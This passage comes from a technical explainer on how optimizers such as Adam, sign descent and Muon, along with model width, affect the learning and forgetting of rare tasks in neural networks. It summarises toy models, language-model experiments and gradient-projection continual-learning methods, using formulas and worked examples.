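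If the common task required w1 = 1 and the rare one w2 = 1, their directions would still be orthogonal, but each weight would receive a gradient from only one task, so sign descent would learn both at the same speed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show this contrast in *Physics of Skill Learning* with a loss made of four squared terms, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each term had its own parameter, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. When they rotated the loss so that every parameter affected every term, each term began to fall only once the one before it was close to zero. Gradient descent behaved the same way in both cases.

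### The Geometry model

Liu and colleagues first trained a small network on two sparse-parity tasks, each of which asks whether a few chosen bits of an input contain an odd number of ones. One task had a frequency of 1 and the other 0.1. Under Adam, the network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its tenfold weaker gradient would suggest ten times as long. They call this the Domino effect.

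To explain it, they built the Geometry model, in which each skill is a direction in weight space. The level of skill i is s_i = (θ − θ₀)·t_i, the distance the weights θ have moved from their starting point θ₀ along the skill's direction t_i. The loss is the sum of p_i(1 − s_i)², where p_i is the skill's frequency (written ε in earlier sections). In the two-task test, they used 1,000 weights, two random orthogonal directions and batches of 128 examples, and gave the rare task a frequency p of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05.

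| Optimizer | Learning time of the rare task as p falls |
|---|---|
| SGD | grows roughly as 1/p |
| Adam | grows, but more slowly than 1/p |
| Sign descent | levels off at about twice the common task's time |

With 1,000 weights, the common task doesn't determine the sign of every weight's update. If the entries of both directions are normally distributed and the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the first steps move about 96% of the weights in the direction that helps the common task and about 54% in the direction that helps the rare one, where chance would give 50%. The rare skill therefore starts growing at about 11% of the speed it would have alone. When Liu and colleagues counted the weights that moved in the direction that helps each task, the common task's count fell as the rare task's rose.

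Adam lies between the other two because its rescaling depends on past gradients. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient (the momentum) and of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Zheng and Song, 2026) separates this step by task for networks that solve differential equations, where one loss measures the error in the equation and another the error at the boundary. The momentum splits exactly into one part per task, but both parts have the same divisor, so a task with large gradients also shrinks the other task's steps.

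These large gradients stay in the divisor for a while after the network has learned the task that produced them. By a rough estimate, the rare task's learning time grows as (1/p)^(2/3) with Adam's usual settings and a run of up to about a thousand steps. This agrees with the Geometry model, where learning time also grows more slowly than 1/p.

### The Resource model

Liu and colleagues then drop the individual weights and treat updates as a resource that the skills divide among themselves. If u_i = 1 − s_i is the part of skill i still to learn, the size of its pull is p_i·u_i, and

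du_i/dt = −η_eff · p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N₀)

Each skill progresses in proportion to its share of the total pull. N₀, the model's only free parameter, represents the part of the updates that doesn't advance any skill. The effective learning rate η_eff is set to 2√n·η for n weights. This seems too high, since a sign step is only √n·η long and can't advance a skill by more than its own length. But η_eff changes only the overall speed, so the model's ratios are more reliable than its step counts.

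The equation implies that u_i = C^(p_i), with one number C for all skills that falls from 1 towards 0. Integrating gives the time to reach a given C:

t = [Σ_j (1 − C^(p_j)) − N₀·ln C] / η_eff

The first part is useful time, which adds up how much of every skill the network has learned, and the second is wasted time. For a rare skill to reach 90%, C^p has to fall to 0.1, so the wasted time is 2.3·N₀/(p·η_eff). The useful time is 0.9/η_eff for the rare skill plus about 1/η_eff for each much more common one, regardless of p.

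With one common task and η_eff = 0.01, the rare task reaches 90% after this many steps:

| N₀ | Rare task with p = 0.1 | Rare task with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 213 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 2,493 |
| 1 | 2,493 | 23,216 |

Learning the common task accounts for 100 steps in every cell, and the rest of the growth is waste. The rare task's learning time hardly depends on its frequency when N₀ is far below p, as under sign descent, and grows as 1/p when N₀ is far above p, as under SGD.

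### Learned skills keep taking up updates

For each optimizer setting, Liu and colleagues fitted N₀ so that the Resource model reproduced the Geometry model's learning curves. The same value still worked when they changed the data, for example from 10 skills to 100 or to a steeper distribution of frequencies. The fitted N₀ rose with the learning rate (except at very small rates), with added gradient noise, and with smaller batches. They explain this by saying that learned skills keep fluctuating around their targets, which produces gradients that take up part of the next updates. Under plain gradient descent, these fluctuations would raise the common task's loss but would not affect an orthogonal skill.

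In the two-weight network, the bouncing can stop progress on the rare task. Suppose the common task's steps straddle its target, so that w1 + w2 alternates between 0.99 and 1.01. The common task then has a pull of 0.0198 on each weight, and the rare task has a pull of at most 0.02. The rare task gets one step, which raises w1 − w2 to 0.02 and lowers the rare task's pull to 0.0196. After that, the common task determines the sign of every step, so the rare task stays 2% learned permanently. If the steps are ten times smaller, w1 + w2 alternates between 0.999 and 1.001, the common task's pull is only 0.00198, and the rare task reaches 90% before it stalls.

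So a lower learning rate can make a rare task learnable, though each step is shorter. If N₀ grows as η², the skills' combined progress is fastest at a learning rate proportional to √(Σ_j p_j·u_j), which falls as the network learns. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason why lowering the learning rate during training helps. If one rare skill remains and the learning rate always has this best value, the skill's learning time grows as 1/√p, which is worse than under ideal sign descent but better than under SGD. If N₀ grows only in proportion to η, the model has no such best learning rate. Because learning-rate decay is useful in language models, they infer that N₀ probably grows faster than η there, but this is a guess, since they did not measure N₀ in a language model.

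### More tasks than dimensions

Liu and colleagues also ran the Geometry model under sign descent with 10 weights and up to 100 skills in random directions, too many for all of them to be orthogonal. The network never learned some skills, and some improved and then declined. Others became worse than they were at the start because their directions partly opposed those of common skills.

They extended the Resource model by replacing p_i·u_i in the numerator with Σ_k C_ik·p_k·u_k, where C_ik is the inner product of the directions of skills i and k. This version reproduced the curves well. For two skills with frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01 and an inner product of −0.2, the rare skill's numerator starts at 0.01 − 0.198 = −0.188, so the rare skill gets worse until the network has learned about 94% of the common one.

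With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fell as 1/rank, the loss fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.34. This matches the exponent that other researchers fitted for DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. Since the model studied here has only skills, directions and frequencies, the match could easily be a coincidence. The loss also dropped suddenly at about 600 weights, fewer than one per skill.

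### Does the competition occur in trained networks?

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a network that received two numbers, x and y, and had to output x² and y², with y equal to zero in 99% of the examples. With Adam, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x² in almost all of 100 runs. When they split the network into two separate ones of half the width, one for each number, x² and y² took about equally long to learn in most runs.

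This fits the optimizer explanation, because separate weights give each task its own scaling. But splitting the network also removes all other interference between the tasks, and the test used only Adam. The success criterion, a mean squared error below 0.001, is also easier to meet on the rare task. If the error averages over all examples, a network that always outputs zero for y² has an error of about 0.002, so training needs to remove only half of it, compared with about 99% for x². The test therefore probably understates the delay.

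Learning one skill after another doesn't by itself show that the two compete. In another test, a network trained equally often on two parities of two bits each and a third parity over the same four bits. The third began to improve only after the network had learned the first two, apparently because the network built it from them. When the third parity used four different bits, the network learned it much later.

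With 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, the loss under the best Adam settings fell at a rate between two simple predictions. One is that a task's learning time is proportional to 1/p, where p is its frequency. The other is that tasks are learned strictly one after another. If the nth task's frequency is proportional to 1/n², the hundredth task takes 10,000 times as long as the first under the first prediction and 100 times as long under the second.

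The only language-model test is indirect. They trained GPT-2 small while giving more weight to the tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest loss, which should include the rare skills. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps sped up learning the most, and doing it for longer reduced the gain. They suspect many of the high-loss tokens are unpredictable. The support for the 1/p law, the twofold delay and the dependence on N₀ therefore comes from toy models with independent skills and convex losses, and the evidence from trained networks is mostly from small ones.

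### Rare items that have their own weights

Sign descent can also help rare items, most clearly in language models, where each word has its own output weights. The simplest model in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) has one adjustable score per word and learns only how often each word occurs. The gradient for a score is the predicted frequency minus the true one, which is tiny for a rare word. The paper proves that the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent, but at most roughly as the square of the logarithm of vocabulary size for sign descent. In a one-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, SGD likewise left the rarest words with a high loss, while sign descent made progress on words of every frequency.

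Here the common words don't block the rare ones, because each score receives its own step, as in the two-weight network with w1 = 1 and w2 = 1. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that with large batches SGD lags behind Adam most on rare words, but that small-batch SGD has no particular trouble with them. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) finds that Adam also has an advantage in regression tasks, which have no classes, so rare words can't fully explain the gap.

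Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix approximately equal. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) solves an idealised version of Muon for a linear classifier whose classes have orthogonal average inputs. With class frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a step of 0.01, the paper's formulas give gradient descent time constants of 160, 235 and 308 steps. Idealised Muon learns the three components completely in 80, 71 and 62 steps, so the rarest class finishes first. The classes don't slow each other even if they share every weight, because Muon rescales singular directions instead of individual weights.

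Vasudeva and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. Muon did better than a sign-based optimizer on the rare classes and had similar accuracy on the common ones. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) similarly reports that Muon learns rare classes in a more balanced way than Adam does. The theory assumes noiseless gradients, which is least realistic for rare tasks.

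### What the optimizer keeps from earlier steps

The second moment can also affect which task a network gets worse at when its training changes. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained pairs of small networks that favoured one of two signals equally but had different training histories. They then gave both networks the same ten updates, which favoured the other signal. One network gained more on the new signal and lost more on the old one. Swapping the two networks' second moments without changing their weights reversed which one shifted further. Resetting Adam cut the difference in one comparison from 0.195 to 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two networks were similar again by update 500, so the effect is more on the speed of change than on where training ends.

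Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) study the momentum instead in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. They trained language models with 135 to 600 million weights to classify the sentiment of a sentence, then the topic of a news article, without further sentiment examples. For every update on the second task, they split Adam's step into the part from stored momentum and the part from the current gradient. They also split the first task's loss into confusion, which measures how badly the model chooses among the first task's answers, and leakage, which measures how much probability it gives to words outside them.

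Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. The models had mostly stopped producing the old answers without losing the ability to tell them apart. Ruscio and colleagues analysed 13 runs step by step and added up the first-order effects. In all 13, stored momentum increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it. In one run, momentum contributed +11.2 nats (units of log-probability) and the current gradient −2.7, while leakage rose by 10.5 in total.

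The harm came mostly from older gradients of the new task. In one run, gradients from the last four updates lowered leakage by 0.65 nats, those 5 to 16 updates old raised it by 3.38, and older ones added 1.84. Momentum left over from the first task added only 0.02, so clearing it at the switch between tasks would have removed very little of the harm.

In selected runs, the researchers cleared the momentum partway through the second task, kept the first step the same length, and trained for 32 more updates. Clearing the momentum lowered the final loss on the old task in all six Adam cases, by an average of 0.127 nats for one model. But at equal loss on the new task, that model's advantage nearly disappeared. Its old-task loss ranged from 0.026 nats lower to 0.004 higher, depending on the new-task loss at which the branches were compared. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning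 the new task more slowly.

Changes in Adam's divisor accounted for only 1.8% to 3.2% of the changes in how the stored momentum moved relative to the old task. These percentages cover the divisor's variation between updates, not its effect on the size of every step, so they don't conflict with the exchange experiment of Takahashi and colleagues.

Forgetting can occur without momentum or rescaling. Under plain SGD, which has neither, the old task's loss rose in five of six runs. With only Adam's momentum removed, the loss rose in all three runs of one model and fell in two of three runs of another, though that second model used a learning rate four times lower. Ruscio and colleagues tested only classification with one-word answers, not longer text.

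## Why do larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones lose?

Noise and optimizer competition both slow the learning of a rare task, but neither explains why a larger model often learns a task that a smaller one misses on the same data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of a network the common tasks leave free. They argue that a small model sometimes learns a rare task late, in which case more data would solve the problem, and sometimes never learns it, however long training goes on. (This paper is separate from the work on null-space walks by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues.)

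A standard formula for the loss of language models shows how "never" is possible:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, L₀ is a floor that no model's loss can go below, and A and B are constants. For the Chinchilla models, α is about 0.46 and β about 0.51. Unlimited data removes the data term but leaves the size term, A/N^α. If training compute is proportional to N × D, the data term is about 0.9 times the size term when a model reaches a given loss with the least compute. A smaller model with unlimited data can therefore match a larger one trained this way only if its size term is at most 1.9 times the larger model's. That requires at least about a quarter as many weights, so a model with a tenth as many could never match it.

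Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the exponents of two power laws. They warn that such laws may not hold for unlimited data, so they use the argument only as motivation. The formula also describes average loss, so we can't tell from it what the smaller model fails to learn.

### Which features does a narrow network keep?

The experiment uses a mixture of 32 tasks with inputs of 1,024 random numbers. Each task depends on its own set of directions in the input, called its features, and no two tasks share a feature. An encoder shared by all tasks compresses the input into N numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task turns these numbers into an answer. N is the network's width, and the encoder can hold at most N directions.

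Each feature has a strength λ, which is how much a task's loss rises if the encoder drops that feature. If the task's share of the data is ε, dropping the feature raises the training loss by ελ. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility and prove that the encoder with the lowest training loss holds the N features with the highest utility. The proof collects all the features into one matrix whose eigenvalues are the utilities. The loss is the sum of all the eigenvalues minus the part the encoder captures, so the best encoder captures the N largest.

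Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another makes up 8%, and each has four features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08.

| Width N | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Common task's loss left | Rare task's loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
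| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 12% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

A network of width 3 can represent most of the rare task, since it could remove 96% of that task's loss if it trained on the task alone. In the mixture it learns none of the task, because learning even the common task's third feature reduces the training loss more than the rare task's strongest feature would. Raising the rare task's share above 10% would also make the width-3 network learn that strongest feature, in place of the common task's third.

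In the paper's steepest mixture, the kth task's frequency falls as 1/k² and the strength of its jth feature as 1/j². The rarest of the 32 tasks makes up 0.06% of the data, and 113 features of other tasks have a higher utility than its strongest feature. By the same rule, the encoder needs a width of at least 114 to hold any of this task, although five units would capture 90% of it if it were the only task.

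Trained networks followed the rule closely. When each task had a single feature and all features were equally strong, networks learned the kth most common task at a width of about k. When some tasks had many features of similar strength and others only a few, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not. A complex task, whose signal is spread over many features, can therefore go unlearned even if it is fairly common. Huang and colleagues also extended the training of six networks, with widths from 8 to 256, from 100,000 steps to a million. On tasks that the utility rule predicted wouldn't fit, the loss stayed near that of a network that always predicts the average.

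### How common tasks push a rare feature out

The encoder's gradient from the common tasks depends only on the part of their signal that it doesn't yet capture. Let R be this unexplained signal, with each task weighted by its share, and μ₁ the highest utility among the common features. Then

size of the common tasks' push ≤ 2√(μ₁R)

A wide network can make R very small, so the common tasks nearly stop changing its weights, while in a narrow network R stays large. In the experiments, the encoder's signal for the rarest task was no better than random until R fell below a threshold that the theory predicted, and then the signal rose steeply. The threshold moved as predicted when the researchers changed how unequal the task frequencies were.

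The actual push can be smaller than the bound. A width-3 encoder that holds the common task's three strongest features has R = 0.058, so the bound allows a push of 0.46. The actual push is zero because those are already the best three features for the common task. As in the spring calculation, the common task pushes back only when a rare-task update moves the encoder.

Suppose one unit holds the weakest of the common features, with utility μ, and a rare-task update turns it by an angle θ towards a rare feature. The training loss changes by

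ΔL = (μ − ελ)·sin²θ

At width 3 in the example, μ − ελ is 0.102 − 0.08, so turning the unit toward the rare feature raises the loss, and further training turns it back. If a width-4 network started with all four common features, the weakest would have a utility of only 0.058, so turning its unit would lower the loss and the rare feature would replace the common one. A rare feature survives only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise hold.

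Turning a unit by an angle θ towards the rare feature raises the loss on the common tasks by μ·sin²θ, where μ is the utility of the common feature the unit holds. The curvature of this loss at θ = 0 is 2μ, so the direction is protected if the unit holds a common feature. If the unit holds nothing the common tasks need, μ = 0 and it can turn freely, in the null space. A network with no spare width has no such unit. As the network widens, each added unit holds a common feature of lower utility, so its direction is flatter, and eventually some directions are exactly flat.

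The threshold μ = ελ is the same as in the spring calculation, but a unit ends up holding only the common feature or only the rare one, whereas a spring settles partway. The rare task exerts no pull on a unit that holds none of the rare feature. The pull and the resistance grow with the angle at the same rate, so whichever is stronger at a small angle stays stronger as the angle increases.

### One unit, two tasks

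The smallest version of the model has a single unit and two tasks of equal strength, one common and one rare. The unit points in the direction cos θ·a + sin θ·b, where a is the common task's feature and b the rare one's. The common task's loss is sin²θ and the rare task's is cos²θ. For a small learning rate η, a step on either task changes the angle:

common-task step: θ → θ − η sin 2θ

rare-task step: θ → θ + η sin 2θ

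If the rare task has a share ε below one half, the average change is −η(1 − 2ε) sin 2θ, which turns the unit towards the common task. When θ is small, sin 2θ is about 2θ, so each common-task step multiplies the angle by (1 − 2η). After G such steps,

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G·θ₀

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and 100 common-task steps between rare-task steps, the angle shrinks to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its earlier value. The unit removes only a fraction sin²θ of the rare task's loss, so less than 2% of the improvement remains. The next rare-task step multiplies the angle by 1.02, far too little to make up for the decay. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 leaves 82% of the angle after the gap, but the rare-task step then adds only 0.2%, so the angle still shrinks from one cycle to the next.

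A model with one unit never learns the rare task, but adding a second unit lets the model learn it late in training. If the first unit holds a, the common task's loss is zero whatever the second unit does, so common-task steps no longer undo the second unit's progress. Starting from an angle of 0.01 radians, the second unit takes about 230 rare-task steps to turn halfway towards b. With 100 common-task steps between consecutive rare-task steps, that is about 23,000 steps in total. In the paper's simulation, where the common task had a 90% share and the rare task 10%, the common task likewise dominated a single unit, while with two units, each unit specialised in one task.

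### Withholding the rare task

To test retention directly, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for 64 to 1,280 steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With batches of 512 examples and a task share of 0.06%, the longest gap puts about 400 rare examples into a single batch.

After each such batch, a narrow encoder briefly picked up some of the rare task's signal but lost it before the next, while wide encoders kept enough for later batches to build on. Longer gaps between these batches reduced the rare task's signal at the end of training at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks. The longer gaps hardly affected the common tasks.

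The utility rule can't explain the effect of the gap, since the rare task's share is the same throughout. Forgetting between batches is one cause. The optimizer may be another, because AdamW and gradient clipping both limit how far one unusual batch can move the weights. A batch with 400 rare examples then moves the encoder less than the same examples would if spread over 1,280 steps, even if the network forgets nothing in between. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. The difference between narrow and wide networks is the stronger evidence, because they all received the same batches.

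### Two invented tasks in language-model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then trained five language models on up to 210 billion tokens of text, using the OLMo pipeline, the Allen Institute for AI's open training code. They call the models 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, although the actual sizes run from 7 million to 4.7 billion weights. The models differ mainly in width, which ranges from 64 to 4,096 numbers per token.

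It is hard to count how often a natural task appears in a large body of text, so the researchers invented two tasks. They picked 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict a third that indicates whether the first has the smaller value. In the addition task, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two, wrapping around to 0 after 99. The researchers put half of the 10,000 possible pairs in the training text and kept the other half for testing. A model can answer the test pairs only by working out the hidden order of the tokens.

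These examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. The addition task showed this most clearly. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, almost all the runs that went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones were of larger models at higher frequencies.

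The effect of model size on the comparison task depended on how often the task appeared in training. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the task against its loss on ordinary text. With roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed nearly the same curve, so size only made learning more efficient. With one example per batch, a share of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models followed the larger ones at first, then left the shared curve one after another and levelled off at different losses. Larger models reached a lower loss on the task with the same amount of compute.

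The researchers also varied the gap between examples of the rare task while keeping its overall frequency the same. They gave the model N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger ones raised the task's loss. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models kept more of the improvement from one group of examples to the next than smaller models did.

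In a model that had mastered the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer's output encoded each token's value in the hidden order. Swapping the values along this direction between two examples changed the model's answer as expected 96% of the time. The direction was easier to find in larger models and when the task was more common in training, as were the periodic patterns that networks use for modular addition.

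Finally, they compared gradients on the first-layer units most involved in the comparison task. They took the gradient over all 10,000 pairs as the task's direction and measured its cosine similarity with the gradient of each batch. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal.

| Model | Whole batch, when it contains the task | Ordinary text only |
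|---|---|---|
| 20M | swings widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | near 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text produced gradients almost orthogonal to the task's direction, so training on it did little to undo the task. In the 20M model, these gradients often had a component along the task's direction by chance. The scatter in this overlap was more than four times as large as in the 1B model, which is the evidence for interference. The average overlap of 0.10 is positive, so it isn't evidence of harm.

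Random vectors would show most of this reduction in scatter. Each first-layer unit has 192 inputs in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. The typical cosine between two random vectors is inversely proportional to the square root of their dimension, so a scatter of 0.09 would fall to about 0.03 if the researchers picked the same number of units in each model. Greater width can therefore reduce collisions between tasks without any careful arrangement of them. But the measurement covers only one task and a selected set of units in one layer, so other layers may behave differently.

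### When most tokens pull against each other

Interference also slows learning on ordinary text, with no injected task. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six language models with 14 to 472 million weights. In each model the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after about 5,000 to 6,000 of the 262,144 steps. They attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves the loss on some tokens worsens it on others by almost as much.

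They measure this with

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the absolute changes

If one token's loss falls by 1 and another's rises by 0.9, the net improvement is 0.1 out of a total change of 1.9, so D is about 0.95. When every token improves, D is 0. The overall improvement equals the average size of the changes times (1 − D). During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut progress tenfold. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which cut progress by another factor of 1.5.

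Larger models were better off after the slowdown. The loss then falls roughly as t^(−r), where t is the number of steps, and r was larger in larger models:

| Model | Loss at the slowdown | r | Fall in loss from ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3% |
| 144M | 3.25 | 0.023 | 5% |
| 472M | 3.16 | 0.035 | 8% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 11% |

Averaged over all weights, tokens' gradients opposed each other slightly more in larger models. But larger models had more individual weights on which the gradients agreed, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that these weights give training more directions that can still improve many tokens at once. This agrees with the idea that width adds free directions, although they didn't measure curvature in those directions or separate rare tokens from common ones.

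The link between D and the slowdown is also partly automatic. As any model nears the best compromise it can reach, its total improvement shrinks towards zero while its losses on individual tokens keep changing, so D has to approach 1. A high D therefore shows that gains on some tokens are cancelling losses on others, but not why the model can't find a better compromise. Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to opposed gradients. They also found that the loss surface along the updates became flatter during the slowdown, which is evidence against overshooting as the cause.

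Interference can explain only part of the benefit of size. Much of the larger models' advantage in loss at the slowdown was already present after 32 steps, when it came mainly from larger gradients. D was also lower for changes measured over more steps, so some of the cancellation is short-lived noise. The experiments covered only language models trained on web text.

### Late or never?

A model by Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, shows how late learning turns into no learning. Each pattern in the data has a strength w between 0 and 1. With probability p at each step, the pattern appears and closes a fraction η of the gap to 1. After every step, the strength shrinks by a small fraction d. On average it settles at

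w* = (1−d)ηp / (d + (1−d)ηp)

Suppose η = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁵. Without forgetting, the pattern reaches 90% of full strength after about 2.3 million steps. With d = 10⁻⁵, it levels off at 9%, and more steps don't help. A pattern ten times as common levels off at 50%. Early in training, before forgetting has much effect, more steps do help the model learn rarer patterns. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that a task will be learned, and a small model can look merely slow for a long time before it levels off.

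Gao and colleagues give every pattern the same forgetting rate and leave out network size. In Huang and colleagues' model, common tasks cause the forgetting, and it shrinks as the network widens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found evidence of such forgetting in pretraining. Later data overwrote most of the trace left by documents that appeared once in the training of OLMo 2 models. Early and late documents were still about equally detectable at the end of training, because the late ones arrived when the learning rate was low and left a weaker trace to begin with.

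The evidence that small models learn rare tasks late, rather than never, is strongest at moderate frequencies. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, the small OLMo models followed the same curve as the large ones, so more training should bring them to the same point. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the share of ordinary facts a model had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Because the models saw only a limited amount of data, this result doesn't show whether the smaller ones would eventually learn the missing facts.

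In the linear model, a rare feature below the utility threshold provably never gets learned, because it isn't part of the best solution. The million-step runs are consistent with this. The learning rate in those runs fell as one over the square root of the step number, so ten times as many steps produced only about three times as much movement. The runs are therefore a weaker test for very slow learning, but this doesn't affect the proof.

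The linear model is probably too strict for real networks. Its inputs are random in all 1,024 directions, so every feature is active in every example. In text, a rare task's features are absent from almost every example, which makes superposition possible. A language model may therefore hold many more rare features than you would expect from its width, but it still has to learn them between updates from the common tasks.

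The language-model runs don't show that small models can never learn rare tasks. With one example per batch, the small models' losses levelled off, but the runs lasted only about 50,000 steps, and the learning rate was falling towards the end. The large models kept improving under the same schedule, which suggests that size matters. Still, a small model might improve with a longer run. With one example every ten batches, a full run contains about 5,000 examples of a task with 5,000 training pairs, so the model sees each pair about once. Failure at that frequency could be due to too few examples.

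Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger or much longer-trained language models, and that other frequencies might give other results. They consider their account one part of the explanation for scaling, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. Forgetting doesn't always decrease as models grow. In a small regression task, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that forgetting rose with the number of weights until that number matched the task's complexity, then fell. The order of the data also matters. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found that small networks that could fit a dataset when trained on it from the start fitted it worse after early training on other data.

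A small model that would never learn a task from one training mixture can sometimes learn it from another. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this with a language model of 124 million weights. They picked the nine grammar tests on which it did worst, all with scores below the 50% expected from guessing, and replaced 1% of its training text with documents that contained the relevant construction. Only about 3,000 sentences in each set of documents used the construction.

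| Model and training text | Words like "ever" after "only" | Reflexives like "himself" in rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 124M, 100 million tokens | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| 124M, 10 billion tokens | 57.8% | 36.2% |
| 124M, 100 million tokens, 1% targeted | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | 63.8% | 49.6% |

Eight of the nine scores rose by 12 to 49 points, and the ninth fell slightly. Replacing 1% of the text with unrelated synthetic documents didn't have this effect. For reflexives, training on a hundred times more ordinary text didn't improve the score, but raising the share of relevant sentences more than doubled it. This fits the utility rule, in which a feature below the threshold can benefit from a higher share of the data but not from more data at the same frequency.

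But the rule also implies that a much larger model would learn the construction from ordinary text, and Llama-3 70B still scored at chance on it. About 30 targeted sentences, or 0.01% of the text, raised the small model's score to 72.3%. So few sentences were enough that the small model probably had the capacity to learn this construction, at least, but lacked examples of it. Neither more text nor a larger model made up for the missing examples.

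## How do continual-learning methods keep updates in the null space, and at what cost?

In mixture training, the old examples push the weights back whenever a new task moves them in a protected direction. Sequential training has no such force, which is why the two-weight network forgot its old task. One family of continual-learning methods, called gradient projection, compensates by removing the part of each update that lies in the protected directions before applying it. This requires some record of which directions matter to the old tasks.

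### Storing gradients or storing inputs

Farajtabar and colleagues published Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) in 2020. After each task, the program takes a sample of that task's examples and computes the gradient of the network's output for the correct class. The gradient of the loss would be of little use, since it is close to zero once the network has learned the task. An output gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the output, so a small step at right angles to it leaves that output unchanged. The program turns the stored gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on, and replaces the new task's pull g with

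g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

Each stored gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, stored 80 gradients per task for a digit classifier with about 90,000 weights. Five tasks therefore require storing about 36 million numbers, 400 times the number of weights. The gradients are also accurate only near the weights at which they were computed. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, used a similar projection to analyse forgetting and recomputed their gradients from old data every 200 steps.

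Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy published in 2021, stores directions of layer inputs instead. It relies on the earlier condition that a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every old input x. The layer's output then stays the same, because

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx = Wx

The steps are:

1. Train on the first task without any restriction.
2. Pass a sample of its examples through the network and collect the inputs to each layer.
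3. Find the main directions of these inputs by singular value decomposition, keep enough of them to hold most of the energy (99%, say), and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
4. On the next task, replace each layer's gradient matrix G with G(I − MMᵀ) before every update.
5. After that task, collect its layer inputs, subtract the part that M already covers, and add the main directions of the remainder to M.

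Step 4 works because an old input x in the stored space is a weighted sum of the columns of M, written x = Mc, where c lists the weights. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so (I − MMᵀ)Mc = Mc − Mc = 0, and the update leaves the layer's output for x unchanged.

In the two-weight network, the only old input is (1, 1), so M holds the single direction (0.707, 0.707). The new task's pull at (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0), and its component along M is 0.354. Subtracting 0.354 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0.25, 0.25) leaves (0.25, −0.25), which moves the weights straight to (1, 0), where both tasks are solved. With η = 0.1, the new task's error shrinks with a time constant of 20 steps, compared with 10 steps without projection and 2,000 in a mixture where the new task has 1% of the data. Projection halves the speed of learning here, but learning is still 100 times faster than in the mixture because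 every example in the batch belongs to the new task.

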